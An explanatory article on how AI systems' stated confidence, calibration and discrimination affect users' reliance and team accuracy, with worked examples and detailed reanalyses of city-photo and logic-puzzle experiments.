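# How overconfident and underconfident AI answers affect the people who use them

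## Stated confidence, accuracy and reliance

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems indicate how likely their answers are to be right. An image classifier that screens blood cells prints a probability beside each label, and a chatbot may write "I'm fairly certain" or "I'm not sure, but". This stated confidence helps people decide whether to accept, check or ignore an answer only to the extent that it matches how often the system is right. In experiments, researchers in psychology, machine learning and human–computer interaction have deliberately displayed more or less confidence than the system's accuracy justified, then recorded which answers people accepted and how many of their final answers were right. This matters because people tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge, and current chatbots rarely express doubt about the answers they get wrong.

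Stated confidence is how much certainty an AI system's answer expresses, whether as a percentage ("80%"), a label ("high confidence") or in words. A hedge is a word or phrase that signals doubt, such as "I'm not sure" in "I'm not sure, but the capital is Canberra". An answer without a hedge is unhedged. The definitions below use percentages because they make the arithmetic easiest.

### Calibration and discrimination

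An AI is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. It is overconfident if only half of those answers are correct, and underconfident if 90% are. Some working systems are underconfident. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes a classifier that recognises cancerous white blood cells with about 94% accuracy but gives cautious probabilities because its developers trained it on the graded judgments of human annotators.

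The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, apply it to people's confidence in their own judgments, and it works the same way for a machine. One sorts the N answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

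ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ N) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers at 95% stated confidence and gets 40 right (80%), 30 at 75% and gets 21 right (70%), and 20 at 55% and gets 13 right (65%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15, 5 and 10 points, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.11. The AI is overconfident in the upper two bins and underconfident in the lowest, but the ECE doesn't show this because it uses the absolute size of each gap. The AI's average stated confidence is 81% and its accuracy is 74%, a gap of only 7 points, because the errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

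Discrimination is separate from calibration. It is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average confidence level. An AI that marks every right answer 40% and every wrong answer 30% discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. The common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that the confidence figure carries no information about which answers are right. Psychologists call the same property metacognitive sensitivity, and forecasters call it resolution. The Brier score, a standard forecasting measure that averages the squared gap between stated probability and outcome, contains calibration error and resolution as distinct components.

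Calibration is also often easier for a developer to fix than discrimination. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) points out that a simple correction after training, which maps each raw confidence figure onto a better one, can often fix calibration. Improving discrimination usually means changing the model or its training.

### Right or wrong, sure or unsure

For a single answer, correctness and confidence give four combinations. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, set them out together with what each costs the user:

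| | AI sure | AI unsure |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Confidence fits; the user can accept the answer | Miscalibrated (underconfident); the user wastes time looking elsewhere, or settles on a worse answer |
| AI wrong | Miscalibrated (overconfident); the user may accept a false answer | Confidence fits; the user has a reason to check |

Calibration describes many answers taken together, so a single mismatched answer doesn't show that an AI is miscalibrated. Even a well-calibrated AI will give plenty of answers that are right but unsure or wrong but sure. Ma and colleagues chose 20 test cases on which their AI was calibrated by design. On ten of them its confidence averaged 60% and six answers were right; on the other ten it averaged 90% and nine were right. Seven of the 20 answers were therefore mismatched, six of them right but unsure and one wrong but sure. Adjusting the percentages could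 not remove these mismatches, because the percentages already matched the accuracy in each group. Only better discrimination, meaning confidence that better separates right answers from wrong ones, would reduce them.

### Counting overreliance and underreliance

To see whether advice changed a person's mind, an experimenter needs to know what the person thought beforehand. In the answer-first design, the user therefore answers alone, sees the AI's advice, then answers again. Psychologists who study advice between people call this the judge–advisor system. In Ma and colleagues' version, participants read a short profile of a real person, with details such as age, occupation and working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They rated their confidence on a slider from 50% to 100%. They then saw the AI's judgment, and some also saw the AI's confidence, before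 giving a final answer.

Overreliance means accepting AI answers that are wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI answers that are right. Ma and colleagues count them from the final answers:

Overreliance = wrong final answers on questions the AI got wrong ÷ all questions the AI got wrong

Underreliance = wrong final answers on questions the AI got right ÷ all questions the AI got right

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that these ratios don't account for what the user thought first. A participant who never reads the advice and is wrong 35% of the time, on easy and hard cases alike, would score 35% for both overreliance and underreliance. The stricter count includes only the questions on which the user's first answer differed from the AI's, and depends on which of them was right. The answer-first design is also less realistic. Few people write down their own answer before asking a chatbot,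 and doing so may make them readier to defend it.

Team accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct after the user has seen the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula that ties it to the two kinds of mistake, on the assumption that the user's errors and the AI's are independent:

Team accuracy = pᵤ × pₐ + pᵤ × (1 − pₐ) × (1 − F) + (1 − pᵤ) × pₐ × H

Here pᵤ and pₐ are the accuracies of the user and the AI alone. H is the share of right advice that a mistaken user takes, and F is the share of wrong advice that a correct user takes. The first term covers questions that both get right, the next covers questions where the user rightly keeps their own answer, and the last covers questions where the user rightly switches to the AI's. Stated confidence can affect team accuracy only through H and F.

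### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, an AI is right 90% of the time on 50 questions and 50% of the time on the other 50, so its overall accuracy is 70%. The user is right 65% of the time on both sets and adopts the AI's answer only when its stated confidence exceeds 65%. This rule is sensible for someone who takes the stated confidence at face value, because it picks whichever answer is more likely to be right.

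When the displayed confidence matches the AI's accuracy, the user adopts the AI's answers to the first 50 questions and gets 45 right, then uses their own answers for the rest and gets 32.5 right on average. Team accuracy is 77.5%, higher than either would achieve alone. The table shows what happens when only the displayed confidence changes and the AI's accuracy stays the same.

| Display | Shown where AI is 90% accurate | Shown where AI is 50% accurate | ECE | AUC | Right AI answers adopted (of 70) | Wrong AI answers adopted (of 30) | Team accuracy |
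|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0.74 | 45 | 5 | 77.5% |
| 20 points added (capped at 100) | 100% | 70% | 0.15 | 0.74 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 20 points subtracted | 70% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.74 | 45 | 5 | 77.5% |
| 30 points subtracted | 60% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 | 65% |
| Figures swapped | 50% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 25 | 25 | 57.5% |
| Same figure everywhere | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 70 | 30 | 70% |

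Adding 20 points to the AI's stated confidence lifts its weaker answers from 50% to 70%, above the threshold at which the user follows it. The user then copies every answer and scores the same as the AI would alone. Subtracting 30 points pushes even the strong answers below the threshold, so the user follows none of them and gains nothing from the AI. Subtracting 20 points changes no decisions, although it produces a worse expected calibration error (ECE) than adding 20. A uniform shift in confidence does harm only when it moves some answers across the user's threshold.

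The confidence level above which a person should adopt an AI's answer differs between users. Someone who is right 75% of the time, and so adopts only answers above 75%, reaches 82.5% accuracy when the AI states its confidence honestly. If the AI understates its confidence by 20 points, its best answers are shown as 70% instead of 90%, this user stops adopting them, and team accuracy falls to 75%. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves more generally that users who act to maximise their payoff can safely take predictions at face value, whatever the decision, if and only if the predictions are perfectly calibrated. The paper therefore measures miscalibration by the payoff a person loses by trusting the prediction. By that measure, stated confidence can be far from accurate without harming a particular user, but a designer who does not know users' thresholds cannot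 tell which errors are harmless.

### Calibration on average is not enough

The swapped display gives the worst result in the table, worse than the user working alone. Its average stated confidence is 70%, exactly the AI's average accuracy, so comparing only the two averages would not reveal the problem. ECE does detect it, but ECE misses the problem in the last row, where the AI marks every answer 70%. That AI is fully calibrated, since 70% of its answers are right, and its ECE is zero. The user still loses 7.5 points against the honest display because a constant 70% doesn't show which answers to reject.

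*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes how users misread poorly calibrated confidence scores and get no information from scores with no discrimination. Users can in principle correct for poor calibration. If they learn that the AI's scores run 30 points low, they can add 30 points. Less plausibly, they could learn that higher scores go with less accurate answers and read the scores in reverse. But experience can't make the scores useful if the AI reports 70% confidence in every answer.

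Li and Steyvers built their theory around a user who can make such corrections. Their ideal user knows how often the AI is right at each level of stated confidence, and finds the switch-point, the level at which the AI is as likely to be right as the user. The user keeps their own answer below that level and takes the AI's above it. A uniform shift in the AI's stated confidence does no harm to this user, because team accuracy depends only on the user's own confidence, the AI's accuracy and its discrimination. A less accurate AI can therefore be the better adviser if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The exception is a user who knows nothing about the subject, who should always follow the AI, so that only the AI's accuracy matters.

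They tested this on 110 people recruited online in the United States. In each of 100 rounds, participants watched a three-second animation of coloured dots and named the most frequent colour (150 dots, against 100 for each of the other three). They rated their confidence, saw an assistant's answer and its confidence, could revise, and then learned the correct answer. Four groups had assistants that were 66% accurate, with AUCs of 0.50, 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99. These groups were right between 53% and 57% of the time before advice, and 67%, 69%, 73% and 78% of the time after it, in order of AUC. A fifth group's assistant was only 55% accurate, no better than the participants themselves, but had an AUC of 0.99. That group also reached 78%, significantly better than the three groups whose assistants were more accurate but whose confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

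If each group's unaided accuracy is treated as the same on every question, Li and Steyvers' formula gives an ideal accuracy of about 66%, 71%, 75% and 82% for the first four groups and 78% for the fifth. The participants achieved most of the possible gain. But they saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn how often an assistant's answers were right when it gave a confidence of "60". Chatbot users seldom get that feedback. The groups were also small, with 21 to 23 people each, and counting dots is very different from asking for medical or legal advice. The experiment is good evidence that discrimination helps people who can learn the scale, and weaker evidence about people who see a confidence figure only once.

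A language model's confidence does not always differ much between its right and wrong answers, which leaves users little to learn from. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers and confidence ratings from GPT-5-mini on nine sets of questions and corrected the confidence against observed accuracy. They then had a program use confidence thresholds to choose between the AI's answer and the human raters' answer, much as the user does in the worked example. On the 952 test questions, this raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from noise in this study. The gain was small partly because the people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and partly because the model's confidence was similar on its right and wrong answers. On the three sets that asked raters to detect deception,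 the AUC was about 0.50 by every method they tried.

A quiz competition between teams of expert players and AI agents supports the same conclusion. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) covers 24 matches and 1,440 decisions on whether to adopt an AI suggestion. It reports that the models' confidence was near chance as a guide when player and AI disagreed, which is the only time a user needs it.

### Do people follow the more confident side?

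The worked example assumes a user who compares two figures and goes with the higher. An early experiment, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), found that people respond to the AI's figure in roughly this way. They switched to its prediction more often when they could see its confidence, and a score above 80% raised their trust significantly. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that trust often rises with high confidence ratings even when the AI is inaccurate.

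Ma and colleagues studied people's confidence in their own answers as well as the AI's confidence. In their third study, 117 people did the income task with an AI that displayed its confidence and was right 75% of the time. About half of them first had a feedback session that showed how their own confidence compared with their results. In disagreements, this trained group followed whichever side was more confident more often than the untrained group did, and it underrelied on the AI less. The trained group made fewer errors than the untrained group when the AI's confidence matched its correctness, but more when the AI was sure and wrong or unsure and right. People who weigh confidence sensibly are therefore more exposed to an AI whose confidence is misleading.

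In the same study, people followed the rule less closely without training, and participants switched to the AI's answer in only 27% of disagreements. Stubbornness may not be the explanation, since the trained group was right 78% of the time before seeing any advice, slightly more often than the AI. Overreliance did not fall significantly. In the first study, which compared 50 people who saw the AI's confidence with 44 who did not, those who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, and their accuracy was no better. All of these results come from a low-stakes task with a calibrated AI. Ma and colleagues never distorted the confidence it displayed, so the comparison of good and bad confidence depends on the cases the model happened to get wrong.

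Other work suggests that reliance changes gradually rather than at a fixed threshold. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that, across 206 disagreements with an AI, 27 people adopted its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least sure of their own and 35.9% when they were most sure. These figures show no sharp break, though the sample is small and the analysis was done after the fact. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) likewise treats the fixed threshold as a convenient simplification in earlier models. It describes real reliance as closer to a probability that shifts with the user's trust and with what they have seen the AI do.

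The shape of that curve affects how much a misleading display should reduce accuracy. Suppose the user in the worked example adopts each answer with a probability equal to its stated confidence. Team accuracy is then 72.5% with accurate confidence figures, 72.25% when 20 points are added to them, 71.5% when 20 are subtracted and 71% when 30 are subtracted. The large losses from uniform shifts therefore shrink to at most 1.5 points. Swapping the figures still lowers accuracy by 8 points, to 64.5%, slightly below what the user would have scored alone.

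## Confidence percentages ten points too high or too low

In the worked example, shifting every confidence percentage by the same number of points does harm only when it moves answers across the user's threshold, and the harm shrinks if reliance changes gradually. Researchers at the National University of Singapore tested such a shift on 252 people in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and Lee, February 2024; expanded by Li, Yang and colleagues, April 2024). They raised or lowered an AI's stated confidence by ten points without changing its accuracy. Either change reduced the benefit people got from the advice by around two-fifths, and telling them about the mismatch did not clearly restore it.

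### The city-photo task

Participants decided whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The study used the answer-first design, and participants saw the AI's choice with its confidence shown as a percentage and a pointer on a colour bar. The AI was a script, with its answer and confidence score for every photo fixed in advance, so Li and colleagues could change the scores while keeping its accuracy at 70%. People working without help averaged 65.1% on these photos, only slightly below the AI.

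The underconfident AI's stated confidence averaged 60%, the calibrated AI's 70% and the overconfident AI's 80%. Li and colleagues recruited 126 people for each of two experiments through Prolific, an online panel, and randomly assigned 42 to each AI. Everyone did ten practice photos, answered a survey about the AI, and then did 30 scored photos without feedback. The experiments differed only in the practice. In the first, participants got no feedback on the practice photos. In the second, they read a description of the AI's calibration and got feedback on each practice photo.

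Individual scores were within 15 points of the average. According to the February version, Li, Yang and Lee set them by sorting the 30 scored photos into three groups of ten by difficulty and tying the range of scores to the AI's accuracy on each group.

| Photos | AI's right answers | Underconfident | Calibrated | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest ten | 8 | 65–75% | 75–85% | 85–95% |
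| Middle ten | 7 | 55–65% | 65–75% | 75–85% |
| Hardest ten | 6 | 45–55% | 55–65% | 65–75% |

The scores therefore followed the difficulty of the set. Neither version describes whether scores differed between right and wrong answers within a set, and the supplement does not list the scores photo by photo. If there was no such difference, the calibrated AI's right answers averaged about 71% and its wrong ones about 68%, and the AUC was about 0.61 for all three AIs. That is weak discrimination, but it was the same in every group, so the experiment isolates calibration well. The practice photos had no sets of differing difficulty, and their scores covered a range of only ten points, so participants could not learn from practice that higher scores went with better answers.

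### What people did without a warning

In the first experiment, people's accuracy rose between their first and final answers by 11.9 points with the calibrated AI, 7.2 with the overconfident one, and 6.5 with the underconfident one. Added to the 65.1% that people scored unaided, these gains give a team accuracy of roughly 77% with the calibrated AI and 72% with either miscalibrated one. People with a miscalibrated AI still did better than they would have alone, and slightly better than the AI.

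| AI (average stated confidence) | Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident (60%) | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| Calibrated (70%) | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| Overconfident (80%) | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |

In the paper, misuse means overreliance and disuse means underreliance. Overconfidence raised the misuse rate without changing the disuse rate, while underconfidence raised the disuse rate without changing the misuse rate.

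The losses are larger than the simple models predict. The fixed-threshold user in the worked example, who is right 65% of the time on every photo, would lose only 1.7 points to either shift. Real participants lost about three times as much, probably because they were more sure of some photos than others. Someone who recognises a San Francisco street can keep that answer and take the AI's advice on the photos that could be anywhere. The calibrated group seems to have done this well, since it gained nearly twice as much as the fixed-threshold user would. Participants therefore had more to lose from a misleading score.

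Most people with a miscalibrated AI did not notice the problem. After the practice photos, Li and colleagues explained the three kinds of calibration and asked each participant which one described the AI. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI (26%) called it overconfident, and 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI (29%) called it underconfident. Most people in every group chose "well-calibrated": 27 with the overconfident AI, 28 with the underconfident one and 32 with the calibrated one. Ratings of trust in the AI's scores, predictions and general ability did not differ significantly between the groups.

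This is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it may seem. Participants got no feedback, so they could check the AI only against their own answers, which were wrong about a third of the time. Ten photos are too few to tell 70% accuracy from 80% that way. The result does show that most participants, unable to check the scores, assumed they were accurate and acted on them.

### What the misuse and disuse rates count

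Neither version prints a formula for these rates, and the wording changed between February and April. The February version's main text amounts to this:

Misuse = right first answers given up for a wrong AI answer ÷ questions on which the user was first right and the AI wrong

Disuse = wrong first answers kept despite a right AI answer ÷ questions on which the user was first wrong and the AI right

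These counts are stricter than those in the April version, which defines misuse as the percentage of tasks on which the participant switched to an incorrect AI answer, and disuse as the percentage on which the participant did not switch to a correct one. The April version does not specify which tasks make up the total.

The February formula for disuse cannot have produced the published figures. If the calibrated group had rejected 73% of the AI's corrections, accepting the other 27% could have added at most 9.4 points, because only about 35% of first answers were wrong. The group gained 11.9 points.

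The published disuse rates exactly match a different count. The AI was right on 21 of the 30 photos, so a group of 42 people gave 882 answers on those photos. The published rate of 73.016% is 644 of 882, and the rates of all six groups in the two experiments correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 882. The disuse rate therefore includes every photo on which the AI was right and the user did not switch, even when the user had already given the same right answer. A participant who knew every city and never switched would have a disuse rate of 100%.

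The groups can still be compared, because random assignment should make their first answers similar. But the 83.3% figure is not the share of good advice that people rejected. If people's first answers were wrong on about 35% of the photos that the AI got right, the calibrated group rejected roughly 23% of the AI's corrections and the underconfident group roughly 52%.

Subtracting the disuse count from 882 gives the number of wrong answers that people corrected by switching to the AI's answer. Multiplying the accuracy gain by the 1,260 answers in a group gives the net increase in right answers. Subtracting this increase from the number of corrected answers gives the number of right answers that people gave up, provided that those who changed their answer nearly always changed it to the AI's.

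| AI, first experiment | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 147 | 65 | 82 |
| Calibrated | 238 | 88 | 150 |
| Overconfident | 236 | 145 | 91 |

People with the overconfident AI corrected as many of their own mistakes as people with the calibrated one, but gave up 57 more right answers. People with the underconfident AI corrected 91 fewer mistakes than people with the calibrated one, but also gave up 23 fewer right answers. The published misuse rate does not reflect this small benefit of caution.

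The misuse rate is harder to reconstruct. Under the February formula, 145 lost answers and a rate of 41.3% would mean that the overconfident group's first answers were right on about 93% of the photos that the AI got wrong. The same calculation gives about 58% for the underconfident group. A gap that wide is implausible because the groups had the same task and similar familiarity with the three cities. The published rates are much closer to the share of all switches that ended on a wrong answer, which was about 38% for the overconfident group, 27% for the calibrated group and 31% for the underconfident group, based on the counts above.

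On that reading, 41.3% means that about two in five switches to the overconfident AI's answer were mistakes. The AI was wrong on 378 occasions in each group. Users gave up a right answer for its wrong one on 38% of those occasions with the overconfident AI, 23% with the calibrated one and 17% with the underconfident one. The published figures get the direction right, but they should not be compared with overreliance rates from other experiments.

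### What the mediation analysis adds

Li and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which splits a treatment's effect into the part that passes through a measured intermediate step and the part that doesn't. Here the treatment is a miscalibrated score, the outcome is the accuracy gain, and the intermediate steps are the adoption rate (how often people switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed with it) and either misuse or disuse. For each step, the analysis estimates how much the miscalibrated score changed it and how strongly it is associated with the accuracy gain when the other variables are held fixed. The product of these two estimates is the indirect effect through that step.

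For the overconfident AI against the calibrated one, in points of accuracy gain:

−4.7 (total) = −6.2 (through misuse) + 2.9 (through adoption) − 1.3 (left over)

For the underconfident AI against the calibrated one:

−5.4 (total) = −9.1 (through disuse) + 3.2 (through adoption) + 0.5 (left over)

The remaining effects are too small to distinguish from zero, so Li and colleagues say that misuse, disuse and adoption "fully mediated" the harm. The positive terms reflect changes in how often people switched. Overconfidence made people switch more often, which helps for a given misuse rate because it brings in more right advice. Underconfidence made people switch less often, which helps for a given amount of right advice taken because people take fewer wrong answers. This reduction in wrong answers offset about a third of the loss from disuse.

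The displayed percentage can change a final answer only by changing whether the person switches, so its effect had to pass through switching. The accuracy gain is also calculated from the same 30 answers as the misuse and disuse rates, so a close relation between them is partly a result of the arithmetic. The analysis therefore provides little evidence about causes, and it doesn't show why people switched. The February version used a simpler model with one intermediate step at a time and, as one would expect, also found full mediation.

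### What changed when people knew

People may misuse a miscalibrated score because they believe it, so the second experiment tried telling them that it was off. Each participant first read a message that named the AI's type and gave an example. For the overconfident AI, the example was a system that shows 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. For the underconfident AI, it was one that shows 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm that they had understood. During practice they learned after every photo whether their final answer was right, and at the end they saw the AI's accuracy and their own.

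Recognition rose to 31 of 42 people (74%) for the overconfident AI and 32 of 42 (76%) for the underconfident one. The message had given them the answer, so these figures mostly measure whether people remembered and believed it. About a quarter of each group did not. Of the 42 people with a calibrated AI, 8 called it overconfident after reading that it was calibrated.

The warning hardly changed the accuracy gain. With the overconfident AI, the gain was 8.0 points for people who got the warning and 7.2 for people who didn't. It was 7.0 against 6.5 with the underconfident AI, and 12.5 against 11.9 with the calibrated AI.

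| AI, second experiment | Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 44.9% | 174 | 86 | 88 |
| Calibrated | 58.8% | 241 | 83 | 158 |
| Overconfident | 46.1% | 173 | 72 | 101 |

With the overconfident AI, the warning lowered trust in the AI's scores, as intended, from 4.9 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. But trust in its predictions also fell, from 5.2 to 4.4, although the AI was still right 70% of the time. People who saw the warning switched to the AI's answer in only 46% of disagreements, compared with 70% for people who didn't see it. They gave up 73 fewer right answers than the group without the warning, but they also corrected 63 fewer wrong ones. Overreliance had largely turned into underreliance, and the net improvement was only ten answers out of 1,260.

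The underconfident AI's advice was better than its scores suggested, so people should have followed it more. Their switching rate rose only from 40.5% to 44.9%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The message should also have raised their opinion of the AI's answers, but their trust in its predictions dropped from 5.0 to 4.4. That was as far below the calibrated group's trust as in the group with the overconfident AI.

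In principle, people could have corrected the overconfident AI's scores by subtracting ten points from each. But the message gave only the direction of the error, and the gap in both examples was 20 points, twice the real one. Someone who subtracted 20 points would have lowered the AI's average to 60%, below the 65% that people managed alone, and would have rejected advice worth taking. This may explain part of the overcorrection, though Li and colleagues did not test it. It cannot explain the results for the underconfident group, because adding 20 points to those scores would have led people to follow the AI more.

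Li and colleagues offer a social explanation. People tend to treat computers as they treat other people, and they may distrust a boastful colleague for seeming arrogant and a diffident one for seeming unskilled. This remains a conjecture, because the survey did not ask whether the AI seemed arrogant or incompetent. A non-social explanation is that a fault in one part of a system is some reason to doubt the rest of it. People who learn that a car's fuel gauge is wrong may well start to doubt its brakes.

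Trust, as the survey measured it, explains only part of the change in disuse. In the second experiment, each extra point of trust in the AI's predictions was associated with a disuse rate 4.4 percentage points lower. Informed people with the overconfident AI trusted its predictions 0.6 points less than the calibrated group did, which would predict about 2.6 percentage points more disuse. The actual difference was 7.7 percentage points. Trust also accounted for only about 12% of the variation in disuse between people.

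The second experiment doesn't show what made people rely less on the AI, because the message, the feedback on each photo and the summary of accuracy always came together. Feedback alone is an unlikely cause, since the calibrated group also received it and its trust and accuracy held up. The more likely causes are the unfavourable label, seeing that the scores didn't match the results, or both. Participants also couldn't keep learning once the scored photos began, whereas those in Li and Steyvers's study got feedback after every trial.

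### Sample size, missing groups and versions

With 42 people per group, the main effects are real but the estimates are imprecise. In the first experiment, the supplement's 95% intervals are 1.4 to 7.9 points for the loss from overconfidence and 2.1 to 8.7 points for the loss from underconfidence. The second experiment, with new participants, found nearly the same losses (4.5 and 5.6 points), and the two together are better evidence than either alone. But the same team ran both experiments with the same photos, so the results could still depend on something peculiar to the task.

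The conclusion that informing people "does not improve" outcomes is stronger than the data allow. For the overconfident AI, the difference between informed and uninformed people was 0.8 points, and the published standard deviations imply a 95% interval of about −2.4 to +4.0. The loss to recover was 4.7 points, so the warning might have recovered most of it or none, and the sample was too small to show which. The evidence for a shift from misuse to disuse is stronger, because both rates changed significantly.

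The two versions also differ on how the second set of participants was formed. The February version describes a single experiment in which Li, Yang and Lee randomly assigned all 252 people to one of six groups. The April version describes two consecutive experiments, with the first as a baseline for the second. If the April account is accurate, people were not randomly assigned to receive the warning, and some of the difference between informed and uninformed people could come from when they took part. Comparisons between the three AIs within each experiment don't have this problem.

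All the results here come from the April version, whose supplement gives the mean, standard deviation and test for each comparison. Group averages that also appear in the February version are the same. The latest revision is retitled *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*. *Li et al. 2024*, a reader's published notes on that revision, records the same task, the same 126 people per experiment and the same direction of results, with "overreliance" and "underreliance" replacing "misuse" and "disuse".

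The study shows that a score ten points off is worse than an accurate one. It doesn't show whether an inaccurate score is worse than none, because no group in either experiment saw the AI's answers without a score. Li and colleagues argue against hiding miscalibrated scores because users would lose the benefits of seeing the AI's uncertainty, but their experiments didn't test this.

According to the February version, participants rated their confidence in their first answer on a slider, and the screen then showed that rating beside the AI's. Users may not have weighed these two confidence levels separately. In a later randomised experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025, *As Confidence Aligns*) found that people's confidence in their own judgment moves towards the confidence the AI states. If that happened with the city photos, an inflated score may have raised people's confidence in both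 themselves and the AI, and a deflated one may have lowered both. The ten-point gap on the screen would then have been smaller in the user's mind.

Identifying cities is also a low-stakes task at which people and the AI were almost equally good. Li and colleagues expect that people might be more conservative in medical or military decisions, where a wrong answer does more harm. With the AI at 70% accuracy and people at 65%, the extra switching caused by overconfidence made people give up more right answers without correcting more of their mistakes. If the AI were far more accurate than its users, overconfidence could raise their scores by pushing them to accept its answers, as Li, Yang and Lee acknowledge.

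## Logic puzzles with an AI sure of wrong answers and unsure of right ones

Li and colleagues shifted every confidence score in the same direction, so their AI was either overconfident or underconfident throughout. An AI can also be too sure of some wrong answers and not sure enough of some right ones. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave such an AI to 184 people solving logic puzzles. People's accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles where the AI's confidence matched its correctness, but by only 2 points where it did not. The gap is good evidence that people follow confidence labels, but weaker evidence about the value of a calibrated AI, because all the answers came from one AI whose labels, taken together, gave almost no indication of which answers were right.

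### A scripted AI that is right half the time

The participants were adults, aged 29 on average, who used their own devices. Each worked through 20 puzzles with five possible answers, taken from a book of intelligence tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck and from a mathematics website. In an earlier pilot, people working without help got about 26% right, little more than the 20% expected from guessing.

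The study used the answer-first design. Participants picked an answer and rated their confidence in it on a four-point scale. They then saw the puzzle again with the AI's answer and an Italian phrase equivalent to "the system is highly confident", "moderately confident" or "slightly confident". They could change their answer and rating, and they rated how useful the advice was. The AI was a script that gave the right answer to 10 of the 20 puzzles. Everyone saw the same puzzles, advice and labels in the same order.

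Fregosi and colleagues set the AI's confidence separately for each answer. On eight puzzles its confidence matched the answer, because it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. On the remaining five it had medium confidence, to make its behaviour more believable. They call the eight answers calibrated and the seven miscalibrated, but "matched" and "mismatched" are clearer for single answers.

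| | Matched (8 puzzles) | Mismatched (7 puzzles) | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Odds of following wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Odds of rejecting right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 | 0.53 | 1.44 | 5.96 |
| Usefulness rating (out of 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 | 2.48 | 2.24 | 1.87 |

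Appropriate reliance is the share of answers that showed a good response to the AI's advice. An answer counts if the person ended up right although the AI was wrong, or corrected a mistake when the AI was right. If the person and the AI were both right from the start, the answer counts only if the person's confidence rose, and if both were wrong throughout, only if it fell. Someone who was already right and totally confident couldn't become more confident, so their answer counts as a failure when the AI was also right. The 0.47 for matched answers therefore doesn't mean that people handled the other 53% badly, although the comparison with 0.25 is still informative.

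People rated advice as more useful when the AI was confident (2.48) than when it was doubtful (1.87). Whether the confidence was justified made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09).

### What odds of 6.29 mean

The odds of 6.29 for rejecting right advice are higher than the actual number of people who kept a wrong answer for each one who took the AI's right answer. On puzzles where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the paper counts the answers that stayed wrong and those that the person corrected. It converts each count into odds against all the other answers in the condition, including answers to puzzles on which the AI was wrong, and then divides one set of odds by the other.

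The paper does not print the counts, but its figures are precise enough to recover them. The odds ratios of 6.29 in the mismatched column and 5.96 in the low-confidence column both come from the answers on which the AI was right but doubtful. Only the total differs, with 1,288 answers (seven puzzles and 184 people) in the first column and 1,472 (eight puzzles) in the second. About 446 answers that stayed wrong and 100 that people corrected give both ratios and reproduce the published 95% intervals almost exactly. In the mismatched column, for example, the odds are 446 to 842 (0.530) and 100 to 1,188 (0.084), and their ratio is 6.29.

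The real ratio was therefore about 4.5 to 1. When the AI was right but doubtful, 82% of the people who had started with a wrong answer still had a wrong answer at the end. The matched figure of 0.54 corresponds to about 38%.

The same figures imply that the AI had high confidence on seven puzzles and low confidence on eight. Since it gave ten right answers, it must have been right with low confidence on three, four or five puzzles. Five can be ruled out because it would leave no right answers at medium confidence, and the paper reports a figure for those. Three is implausible because it would mean that 546 of 552 first answers on these puzzles were wrong. Four is the plausible number because it puts people's first answers at 26% right, the same as in the pilot. The table below is therefore a reconstruction from published odds, and its percentages are approximate.

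| AI's answer | Confidence label | Puzzles | How people responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 4 | Corrected 62% of their wrong first answers |
| Right | Medium | 2 | Corrected 42% |
| Right | Low | 4 | Corrected 18% |
| Wrong | High | 3 | Gave up 33% of their right first answers |
| Wrong | Medium | 3 | Gave up 9% |
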